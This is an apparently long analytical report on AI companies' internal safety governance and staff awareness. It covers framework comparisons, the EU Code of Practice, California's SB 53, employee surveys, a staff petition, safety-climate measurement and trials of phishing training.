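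No company does well in every column. NVIDIA's drills should teach its engineers what to do in an emergency, but its framework gives them little help with reporting a colleague who skips a test. Microsoft's staff have a protected reporting channel but little to teach them when to use it.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review a decision, but version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". An employee can no longer use the framework to find out who might review a decision, although Google may well list the names on an internal page.

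Anthropic's change is the one most likely to have helped the engineer in the launch-day example. In February 2026, the company revised its internal policy on reporting breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and it published the new text in March. According to Anthropic, the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about a possible violation. An engineer who isn't sure whether a slightly retrained model counts as a new one wants to ask someone quickly, without accusing anyone.

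OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Safety Advisory Group as made up of safety leaders from several teams, so it depends less on one person than a single officer's role would. The company's leadership can override the group's advice. The table's entries for OpenAI come from version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025. They may become outdated, because eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its rules. Anthropic's entries on training and anonymous reports come from version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since replaced.

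Staff may also have more than one framework to keep track of, so an employee told to "check the framework" might reasonably ask which one, and which version. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has both a Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an August update to the Frontier Governance Framework's page, but it only replaced one link to an OpenAI article with another.

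### Grades for governance

The Future of Life Institute considers more than the frameworks. For its July 2026 index, it collected evidence on 37 indicators until 3 June, including news reports and answers to a questionnaire that five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, though not every expert graded every subject. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-, while the other four companies failed.

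Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had given the institute some details of their policies or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The better policies offered several ways to report a concern and covered breaches of the safety framework, but they were much weaker on what happens after a report. Even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigations and on checking that the system works, so their employees cannot find out how the company will investigate a concern.

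The panel also thought that several companies had behaved worse than their policies suggested. It criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a former employee from criticising the company. It also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind and a disputed dismissal at OpenAI. These events came before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers that autumn.

The weakened pledges the institute found affect staff awareness as well as safety. Several companies now make some of their obligations depend on what their competitors do. One reviewer wrote that under such terms "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". An engineer can learn and apply a fixed rule, such as stopping at a given test result. If the rule depends on whether a competitor has equivalent safeguards, she doesn't have the facts to apply it, and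 perhaps only a few executives do. This reduces the number of people needed to carry out the commitment, but also the number who could notice a breach.

The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several members of the panel share its worries. Mistral, which came last, objected that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and let customers build in their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it wouldn't excuse Mistral's lack of a channel for staff to raise concerns. The institute concedes that it may undervalue safety culture by focusing on what it can document.

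### Who must answer for what under the EU code

The EU's Code of Practice is more specific than most of the frameworks about who should do what. Independent experts drafted it to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". Its drafters assumed this would mean between five and 15 companies. Measures 8.1 to 8.3 of the chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security Chapter*, cover responsibility inside the company.

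Measure 8.1 requires a company that signs the code to define responsibilities for systemic risk "across all levels of the organisation". It lists four kinds of responsibility and describes an arrangement for each that the EU will presume to be good enough.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Arrangement presumed sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A committee of the board, or a suitable independent body |
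| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with duties passed down to operational managers |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with the risk work and checking it | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the measures are adequate | Someone such as a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

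The company must spread these duties across five levels, as suits its structure: the board or a similar independent body, the executives, the relevant operational teams, and, if it has them, internal auditors and external auditors. Engineers and their managers both belong to the operational teams. The arrangement for ownership extends down to operational managers, and the company decides whether to go further. So a company could satisfy Measure 8.1 without giving any duty to the engineers who retrain its models.

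The rule that the monitoring executive must not also run research is meant to stop people from checking their own work. It could matter for OpenAI, which put safety and research under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, in July 2026. If a different executive monitors the risk work, the company can still use the presumption. If Glaese monitors it, OpenAI would presumably have to show in some other way that its arrangement is suitable, which the code allows.

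Measure 8.2 requires management to oversee the resources that go to the people with these duties. It lists staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly asked for computing power and didn't get it.

Measure 8.3 requires the company to promote a healthy risk culture and to make sure that people with assigned responsibilities take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to systemic risk. It gives seven examples of what would indicate such a culture:

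- Leaders set the tone, for instance by clearly explaining the framework to staff.
- People can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk.
- Those who assess risk have enough independence, and incentives that don't reward excessive risk-taking.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels for doing so and understand the framework.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts properly on what they report.
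- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company doesn't retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that the person has good reason to believe.

The fourth example comes close to the definition of awareness used here. It covers understanding the framework and knowing where to raise a doubt, but not whether people know what the framework requires in their own jobs. Staff could also give encouraging answers to a survey without understanding much.

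### What is binding and what is an example

The AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can show compliance with the Act by following it, and one that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could begin enforcing these parts of the Act, for instance by demanding information or access to a model.

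The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among its signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, NVIDIA, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list.

A company that has signed the code must define responsibilities and promote a healthy risk culture. The seven indicators of a healthy culture are only examples, and the last two are joined by "and/or". Measures 8.1 to 8.3 mention staff hearing about the framework or understanding it only in those examples, so the code doesn't firmly require either. A company that had never surveyed its staff or had its leaders explain the framework could argue, perhaps correctly, that it promotes a healthy culture in other ways.

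Other parts of the code are hard to comply with unless staff know about them. If a company deliberately changes a model already on sale in a way that undermines its earlier case that the risks are acceptable, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the changed version. One of the code's examples is further training that materially alters what the model can do. Someone has to recognise when retraining might have this effect, and the engineer who did it is the most likely to notice.

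The deadlines for reporting serious incidents raise a similar difficulty. A company has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption. The period starts when the company becomes "aware" that its model was involved, but the code doesn't specify whose awareness counts. At OpenAI, the leaders of a related response still hadn't heard about the agents' message board after eight days. The message board alone probably wasn't a reportable incident. But if news of a serious breach spread that slowly, the five-day deadline could pass before anyone who knew about the deadline heard of the breach.

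### Literacy, notices and standards

Article 4 of the AI Act concerns general knowledge of AI, so it has limited relevance to whether staff know their own company's safety commitments. From February 2025, it required companies that provide or use AI systems to do their best to ensure that staff who work with those systems have enough "AI literacy", roughly the skills and knowledge to use AI sensibly and understand its risks. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI would have more of this than almost anyone, but might still not know her employer's rules on retraining. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one on governments and the Commission itself to encourage literacy. The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the member states, so companies relying on Article 4 should check the wording now in force.

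California's SB 53 is more useful here because it makes companies answerable for their own promises. Companies must follow their published frameworks even for models they use only internally, and each framework must describe the internal governance that will put it into practice. Stelling and colleagues note that a violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that earns billions would probably suffer more from the embarrassment than from the fine.

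The law also requires developers to give certain employees clear notice of their rights as whistleblowers, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Those reports must generally go to officers and directors at least once a quarter. Such a channel could have helped with warnings like those that stalled at OpenAI, although a quarterly report could come too late when a launch is days away. The whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The reviewers in the launch-day example would surely qualify, but the engineer who retrained the model might not.

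The clearest requirement for staff awareness is in ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary international standard published in 2023. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work. Its awareness clause requires people working under the organisation's control to know its AI policy, how they contribute to making the management system work, and the consequences of not conforming. A separate control covers ways to report concerns. Organisations can pay an outside auditor to certify that they meet the standard, and the auditor can ask an engineer what the policy requires of her. But the AI policy needn't be the company's safety framework, so an engineer could answer perfectly about customer data and know nothing about dangerous-capability tests.

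The 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST is also voluntary. It recommends making roles and lines of communication on AI risk clear to people throughout the organisation, and training staff and partners for their risk duties. Few of the company frameworks cover partners in much detail, even though Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India involved one.

### Whether paper proves anything

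These documents probably don't show what a company's engineers know, and xAI is good evidence of this. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 58% for culture as a whole, second only to Anthropic's, partly because it promised to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave the company an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The two groups used different methods, and the institute's evidence was more recent, but it seems unlikely that staff at a company with both results know its safety commitments well.

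A company may also train its staff thoroughly without mentioning it in public, so an outsider could wrongly conclude that it provides no training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of AI companies teach engineers their framework. Of those companies, 60% mention the training in the framework, and 20% of the others mention it because they plan to start. Then 75% of the companies that mention training provide it, as do 33% of those that don't mention it. The framework would give an outsider some evidence, but if she relied on it alone, she would be wrong about a quarter of the companies that mention training and a third of the others.

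When a company publishes its safety commitments, other people can notice if it breaks them. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual safety report, and Stelling and colleagues could call this a lapse because xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. They found that Grok 4 had exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework, and that the final framework, published a month later, no longer contained those thresholds. They also found that Anthropic had relaxed one of its security standards, without justifying the change, a week before releasing a model that had to meet it.

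I find this reply convincing for promises about things that outsiders can see, such as published reports.

Promises about staff are harder for outsiders to check. Outsiders can see that a safety report is missing, but they can't see whether NVIDIA held a drill last spring or whether anyone at Anthropic skipped the security training. Auditors could check both. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review about once a year, limited to whether the company had followed its procedures. That limit is a serious gap for judging whether the safeguards work, but it matters less for training, which auditors could largely check through attendance records and a few conversations with engineers.

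Making lapses visible also gives companies a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a precise promise carries a legal risk that a vague one may avoid. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places, and in September Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils. Both companies made these changes before California's governor signed the law, so the fines can't be the whole explanation, although the bill was already public. Engineers can learn less about their company's commitments when the wording is vaguer.

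Companies could make their promises about staff much easier to check by publishing the date of the last safety drill, the share of engineers who have completed training on the current version of the framework, and whether the risk officer has a deputy. These facts would be of little use to a competitor or an attacker, and a company that stopped publishing them could expect questions.

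## Surveys and interviews: what staff say they know

AI companies don't publish how many of their engineers know the safety framework, and no outside researcher appears to have surveyed engineers about it. The available evidence is small interview studies, a few surveys on related subjects, a petition and some journalism. In most of it, people talk about what worries them or what gets in their way, and their knowledge of company commitments comes up only in passing.

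### Interviews with people who work on responsible AI

The oldest of these interviews date from late 2019, almost four years before Anthropic published the first version of its policy. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations about their work on making AI fair and accountable. Fourteen of them did this work alone, and 11 did it in their own time, on top of their official jobs. One said that colleagues who heard about a possible harm would ask, "Whose job is this?" Some of the 26 had left their organisations by October 2020.

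Many of these people were keepers but not owners, and if a lone volunteer left, there may have been nobody to take over. Rakova and colleagues looked for people who did this work and then asked them to recommend others, so they could learn a lot about the keepers but very little about what everyone else at the 19 organisations knew. A few interviewees spoke enthusiastically about new internal courses on responsible AI, but the interviews couldn't show whether the people who took those courses learned anything.

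Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Interviewees generally found engineers and product managers friendly and willing to help. But product managers controlled the time and the money, and teams often consulted the ethics staff only once a model was trained and a launch was close, when even good advice meant a delay. Reorganisations also kept breaking up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. One intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried.

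Four of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning but not on ethics. One, a director at a large technology company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team because the company was well managed and "issues like that rarely surface". But academics had criticised the company's algorithms several times for racial bias. He may have been protecting his employer, but if he meant what he said, he is an example of a senior manager who assumed there were no problems because none were reported.

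A company can also say that safety is everyone's job without its staff agreeing on who that includes. In *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) asked eight people how their teams anticipate what could go wrong with a system. One said that all employees were expected to think about safety, but that the team usually left a designer out of these discussions "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Another said that engineers sometimes kept details from a safety team because they didn't consider the team technical enough.

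Other researchers have found that engineers often see a problem but can't do much about it. For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. The engineers' concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist, but job insecurity and company incentives often stopped them from acting. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) describes more recent interviews in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The researchers call the result "ethical awareness without ethical agency". Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, thinks that "training the individual engineer harder" won't make the difference.

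If Vlasceanu is right, teaching staff the safety framework may waste their time. But the engineers she interviewed knew about general risks, such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions, which is different from knowing their employer's rules. Interviews also tend to favour her explanation, because people readily tell a researcher that their company stopped them from doing the right thing but can't mention a rule they have never heard of.

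It is unclear which way these samples are biased. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections and referrals, and eight took part. People with a complaint may be keener to talk, which would make companies look worse than they are, but the people with the most to lose may also stay away, which would have the opposite effect.

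### Do staff know where to report a concern?

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports people who report wrongdoing at AI companies and campaigns for the companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that a large share of the current and former staff and contractors AIWI interviewed didn't know of their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. This is the most direct evidence of staff awareness at the leading AI companies, though it covers only the reporting system. AIWI doesn't say how many people it interviewed or what it counts as a large share. It also has a cause to promote, and the people who agreed to talk to it may trust their employer less than their colleagues do.

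Two other details from AIWI suggest why ignorance might persist. In an anonymous survey, one insider admitted to not being well informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". At least one former insider said that managers would automatically find out if someone took training on internal reporting. If so, an engineer can't learn how to make a report without revealing that she may be considering one. A company could avoid this by giving everyone the training in their first week.

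AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI. It covers reporting channels, obstacles to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. The short version takes about five minutes. To keep out impostors, AIWI includes trivial questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer.

The survey's design protects respondents but limits what anyone can conclude. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, so AIWI may not be able to compare companies. It says it doesn't intend to rank them. It also can't know how many people saw the survey and ignored it. A company surveying its own staff could do better on both points because it has a list of them, though employees may be less honest with their employer than with a charity.

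Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports a survey by a firm called Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. When asked why, 42% said they feared being blacklisted in the industry and 40% said they feared losing equity.

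The 82% deserves little weight. "AI worker" could mean a researcher at OpenAI or someone who adds a chatbot to a shop's website, and the results depend heavily on how Movchan found its respondents. The question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, over an unlimited period. Someone who once said nothing when a colleague exaggerated a model's test scores would count. Even if the figure were right, it would cover only people who were present and had noticed a problem, so it would measure safety culture more than awareness.

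A large sample wouldn't solve this by itself. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, which they believe is the largest survey of its kind. They wanted to know whether public debate and company priorities matched what researchers think. But a researcher's opinion of the technology doesn't show whether she knows who can stop a launch at her own company.

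### A petition that the executives signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published a petition called Pacing the Frontier. GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day. It had 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, gives a later total of 1,324. By October, 394 people from OpenAI had signed, according to Korbak and colleagues, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed.

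The petition's signatories were addressing the US government rather than their employers. According to Fortune (2026), they asked it to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, its chief research officer and its head of safety. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. The signatories also accepted that no company was in a position to slow down alone, so an executive could sign the petition and still approve a launch without contradicting herself.

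The petition is good evidence that people at every level of these companies were concerned, and also that concern doesn't determine what a company does. The petition didn't give engineers new duties or let reviewers stop a release. Company leaders could already stop one, and said they didn't because of competition.

The petition is not a representative survey, because the signatories chose themselves. If OpenAI had 4,000 employees at the time (an invented figure), just under 10% of them signed, but the other 3,600 would include people who disagreed, people who agreed but disliked petitions, and people who were on holiday. The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half of the signatures on the first day, although Google is far larger, perhaps because they had more colleagues asking them to sign. On that day 267 people, almost a quarter,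 signed anonymously. This is a little surprising, since senior executives' names were at the top of the list, but some people may just have wanted to stay out of search results.

Four months later, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would put profits first.

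In their replies, the companies didn't dispute that staff were worried. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to allow for more security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Altman and Anthropic's alignment lead had both publicly endorsed calls for limits or a slower pace, so it can't be true that all executives fail to understand the danger. Perhaps they understand it but have drawn different conclusions about what to do.

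Two dozen people is a lot for a news story, but it's a poor basis for estimating what thousands of employees think. Reporters reach people who are willing to talk, and those people introduce them to others. "Many employees" is also the sources' estimate of what their colleagues believe, and worried people tend to have worried friends. Mills was trying to find out whether there was a serious dispute inside the companies, and her sources are enough to establish that there was. To find out whether the worry was spreading, a manager would have to ask a random sample of staff the same question every few months.

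*Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, March 2024) described a government-commissioned report in which employees of leading companies voiced serious worries about safety. It is hard to tell from these two articles whether employees were more worried in 2026 than in 2024, because nobody asked the same question in the same way both times.

### How researchers measure safety climate

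Other industries have a more systematic method. In 1980 the psychologist Dov Zohar surveyed workers in 20 Israeli factories about how seriously their managers took safety, and found that the results broadly matched safety inspectors' opinions of the factories. Researchers have since adapted his approach for hospitals, oil rigs and building sites. Staff rate statements, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The most informative statements describe a conflict between safety and another goal, because almost every manager favours safety when there is no conflict. An AI company might use "My manager would delay a launch if the reviewers needed two more days".

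Researchers take the average answer as the level of the climate, and they measure its strength by how much people in the same group agree. Suppose two teams of eight engineers both average 3 on the statement about delaying a launch. Everyone on the first team answered 3, while the second team split between four 5s and four 1s, perhaps because its members report to different managers. An engineer who joins the second team will learn different things depending on which colleagues she works with.

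A common index of agreement compares the variance of a group's answers, s², with the variance that random answers would produce, which on a five-point scale is 2:

r = 1 − s² / 2

If everyone agrees, r is 1. A variance of 0.5 gives an r of 0.75. Researchers often treat anything above about 0.7 as enough agreement to speak of a shared climate. The divided team's r would be below zero, which by convention counts as zero. A team can be unanimous that its manager would ship the model regardless, so high agreement isn't good in itself.

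Several meta-analyses, which combine many earlier studies, have found fewer accidents where the safety climate is better. Michael Christian and colleagues (2009) put the correlation between a group's climate and its accidents and injuries at about −0.4, so climate would account for roughly 16% of the variation between groups. The link was much weaker when they used individual workers' perceptions instead of the group's. Sharon Clarke (2006) found that a good climate was associated with following safety rules and, more strongly, with volunteering for safety work, but that the further link to accidents was weak.

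Some of the correlation also seems to arise because injuries lower climate scores. Jeremy Beus and colleagues (2010) found that past injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted later injuries. This makes sense because workers who have just seen a colleague hurt will think less of their managers' commitment to safety. If OpenAI had surveyed its staff in August 2026, a low score might have been a result of the Hugging Face break-in rather than a sign of its cause. Surveys are therefore most useful when a company carries them out before anything goes wrong. Beus and colleagues also found that workers' beliefs about management's commitment predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of climate.

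It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI companies. The studies mostly count injuries, which are frequent enough to compare between sites, but BP's experience at Texas City suggests that measures that prevent falls and burns may not prevent explosions. An AI company hopes to have no catastrophes, so it could instead compare climate scores with smaller failures, such as releases that went out with an incomplete review. No company has published such a comparison.

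Managers usually give more positive answers about safety than the people who work for them. Sara Singer and colleagues (2003) surveyed staff at 15 California hospitals and found that front-line workers gave more answers suggesting a safety problem than senior managers did. BP's refinery survey showed a similar gap. Managers may be answering from the policy they helped to write, or from reports that others have softened. They may also know about safety measures that workers never see, so the workers aren't necessarily right. The employees who told Mills that their executives were out of touch may have been describing the same gap, but nobody has put the same questions to executives and engineers at an AI company and published the answers.

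Climate surveys measure beliefs about managers, so a company would need to ask separately whether its staff know the rules.

### What an average of 46.5% conceals

Suppose an AI company with 1,000 employees asks all of them who must approve a release, and everyone answers. The results below are invented.

| Level | Staff | Share who know | Number who know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | 20 | 95% | 19 |
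| Managers | 180 | 70% | 126 |
| Engineers and researchers | 800 | 40% | 320 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 46.5% | 465 |

The executives might be pleasantly surprised to hear that nearly half of the staff know. If somebody averaged the three levels without weighting them by size, the figure would be 68%, which sounds better still. But a release doesn't depend on the average employee. Suppose each one involves one executive, two managers and three engineers, and goes properly only if all six know who must approve it. If each person's knowledge is independent of the others', the chance is

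0.95 × 0.70² × 0.40³ ≈ 0.03

or about 3%. The engineers are the main reason that it is so low. Teaching the one uninformed executive would raise it only from 3.0% to 3.1%, while bringing the engineers up to the managers' 70% would raise it to 16%.

For many rules, though, one person's objection is enough. If any of the three engineers can stop a release that lacks approval, the company is safe as long as at least one of them knows the rule, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.60³, or 78%. The same survey result can therefore be alarming or fairly reassuring, depending on how the company runs its releases. A company that can't teach every engineer quickly might do better to let any of them stop a launch.

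The 78% figure holds only if every engineer who knows also objects. If engineers who know object only half the time, each has a 20% chance of both knowing and objecting, and the chance that at least one objects falls to 49%. That chance may be lower still if each engineer expects another to object.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. Engineers in the same team hear the same briefings and ask each other for advice, so they will tend to know or not know together. In the extreme case, if everyone at the same level on a release has the same knowledge, the chance that all six know rises from 3% to 27% (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.40), but the chance that at least one of the three engineers knows falls from 78% to 40%. When one objection is enough, a company is better off with a few informed people in every team than with the same number concentrated in some teams. The company-wide figure would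 be 40% either way, so the company should look at the results for each team.

A real survey could also overstate what staff know. The EU's Code of Practice suggests anonymous staff surveys as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but employees who ignore the framework may ignore the survey as well. If 60% of the informed engineers answered and only 30% of the others did, the company would hear from 192 who know who approves a release and 144 who don't. It would report that 57% of its engineers know, when the true figure is 40%.

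The wording of a question also affects the results. People with only a vague idea may answer yes to "Do you know who must approve a release?" If the company offers four names to choose from, a quarter of those who don't know will guess correctly, so 55% will give the right answer when only 40% know it. It would be better to describe a case, such as a model that an engineer has retrained the night before a launch, and leave a blank space for the approver's name. The answers would take longer to mark, but they would show whether the company's engineers could use what they know.

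## Trials of training and reminders

If a survey showed that only 40% of a company's engineers knew who must approve a release, the company would probably send the rest on a course. But after the course, the engineers might soon forget the rule, or remember it and still let the wrong model ship. Researchers have tested both possibilities in other workplaces, but no such trial at an AI company appears to be public. The largest trials are about phishing, in which criminals send e-mails that trick people into opening a harmful link or typing in a password.

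### How quickly a course wears off

Suppose that knowledge of a rule halves every six months and that each training session restores it completely. The share left t months after a session is then 2^(−t/6). If sessions are T months apart, the share falls to 2^(−T/6) just before each new one, and the average in between is

(1 − 2^(−T/6)) / (0.693 × T/6)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. Yearly training gives an average of 54% and a low of 25%. Quarterly training gives 85% and 71%. Monthly training would raise the average only to 94%, so most of the benefit comes from the first few extra sessions. Timing matters too. If everyone takes the yearly course in January, the whole company is near its low point in December. If people take it at different times of year, about 54% know the rule in any given month.

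*An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time* (Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, 2020) provides data to compare with this curve. A German state surveying office required its staff to attend a security session of three to four hours. The researchers tested 409 volunteers in separate groups, one before the session and the others at several points afterwards. Each person judged which of 20 e-mail screenshots were genuine and which were phishing, with half of each kind. Staff caught 62% of the phishing e-mails before the session and 80% straight after it.

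Someone who distrusts every e-mail will catch all the phishing, so the researchers used a score called d′, which also takes account of false alarms:

d′ = z(share of phishing e-mails caught) − z(share of genuine e-mails wrongly flagged)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, and a person who guesses scores about 0.

| When tested | d′ | Share of the gain left | Share predicted by a six-month half-life |
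|---|---|---|---|
| Before the session | 1.11 | – | – |
| Straight after | 2.13 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 1.60 | 48% | 63% |
| 6 months | 1.45 | 33% | 50% |
| 8 months | 1.39 | 27% | 40% |
| 12 months, no reminder | 1.55 | 43% | 25% |

For the first eight months, staff forgot what they had learned faster than in the model. A half-life of about four months fits better, and at that rate yearly training would give an average of only 42% and a low of 13%. (Lockheed's aircraft-building experience had a half-life of about 17 months at Benkard's rate.) The group tested after a year fits neither curve, because it did better than the groups tested at six and eight months. People may keep part of a lesson permanently, or this result may be chance. The groups tested after the session had only 34 to 54 members each, and the four-month gain of 0.49 has a margin of error of about 0.4.

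Reinheimer and colleagues recommend a reminder after six months, because by then staff no longer did significantly better than before the session. The best estimate, however, is that a third of the benefit remained.

They also tried four reminders at the six-month point, each lasting a few minutes. Straight afterwards, staff scored 1.80 if they had watched a video, 1.73 if they had worked through interactive examples, 1.61 if they had read a written version and 1.56 if they had read a shortened one. None of these reminders restored the original 2.13, so the model is wrong to assume that every session does. But the model may also overestimate how much people forget afterwards. Six months after the reminder, the video group still scored 1.77 and the interactive group 1.96, which is higher than we would expect if knowledge had halved again. These last figures come from 17 and 12 people who had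 volunteered twice, so they are weak evidence at best.

All these people knew they were taking a test, so their scores show how well they could spot phishing when they were trying to, which is easier than spotting it when they aren't looking for it.

### Fake phishing e-mails at work

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured what people did when they weren't expecting a test. In 2023 the hospital system UC San Diego Health sent its staff one fake phishing e-mail a month for eight months, and the researchers analysed the results for 19,789 employees. All staff also had to take a yearly online security course, and in an average month about 84% were up to date.

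People who had just taken the course clicked on links about as often as people who had last taken it more than a year before. After the researchers allowed for differences between the e-mails and other factors, each extra 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of clicking by 0.998, with a confidence interval of 0.996 to 1.000. If anything, then, staff did very slightly better as time passed. If the course had worked and then worn off, people who had just finished it should have clicked least, even if the benefit lasted only a month, as in one earlier study that Ho and colleagues cite.

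The fading curve is of little use for this course because there was no visible improvement to fade. The course may never have changed what people did, or everyone may have learned something lasting the first time they took it. The researchers couldn't detect a lasting effect because the hospital system had no untrained staff to compare with them.

In the second part of the trial, which had a proper control group, the hospital system randomly divided its staff into five groups. People in the control group who clicked on a fake link saw an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and either general or tailored to the e-mail that had fooled them. Training lowered the odds of clicking by 9.5%, which amounted to an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of e-mail mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients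 clicked on a fake message about resetting a password, but 31% clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end, 56% of the staff had clicked at least once.

One reason for the small effect is that few people read the training. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of cases, depending on the version, and completed only 24% of the sessions. People who completed an interactive session later had 19% lower odds of clicking than those who saw one without finishing it. Ho and colleagues think the exercise itself may have helped, since people who finished the plain version showed no such improvement. But people had to answer every question to finish the interactive version and only had to scroll to a button to finish the plain one, so those who finished the interactive version may have been more careful to begin with.

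More worryingly, an earlier trial found that training made employees slightly more likely to fall for fake e-mails. For *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun worked with a company of more than 56,000 people that deals in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight fake e-mails each to 14,733 employees, half of whom would see a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of the e-mails sent to them), and the other half clicked 3,087 times (about 5.2%). Training helped slightly in San Diego, but neither effect is large enough to matter much to a company trying to keep criminals out.

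### Reminders and warnings

The same company tested a second measure that worked much better. It divided staff into three equally large groups and, for two of them, put a warning at the top of the fake messages that the e-mail looked suspicious. The group that saw no warning clicked 3,964 times. The group with a short warning clicked 1,427 times, and the group whose warning listed the reasons for suspicion clicked 1,289 times. A short warning shown as people read the message therefore cut clicks by almost two-thirds. Listing the reasons added little or nothing, as the difference between the two warnings was not statistically significant.

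Unlike a real company, the researchers knew which e-mails were fake. A company's filter would miss some phishing and put warnings on harmless messages, which would teach people to ignore the warnings.

*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial meant to find out which part of phishing training makes it effective. Over six weeks, 4,554 employees of a Swiss company received three fake phishing e-mails. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page. Others got an e-mail the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second mistake would mean compulsory training. A control group got neither. Among people who fell for at least one e-mail, 7.9% of the control group fell for all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got only the warning.

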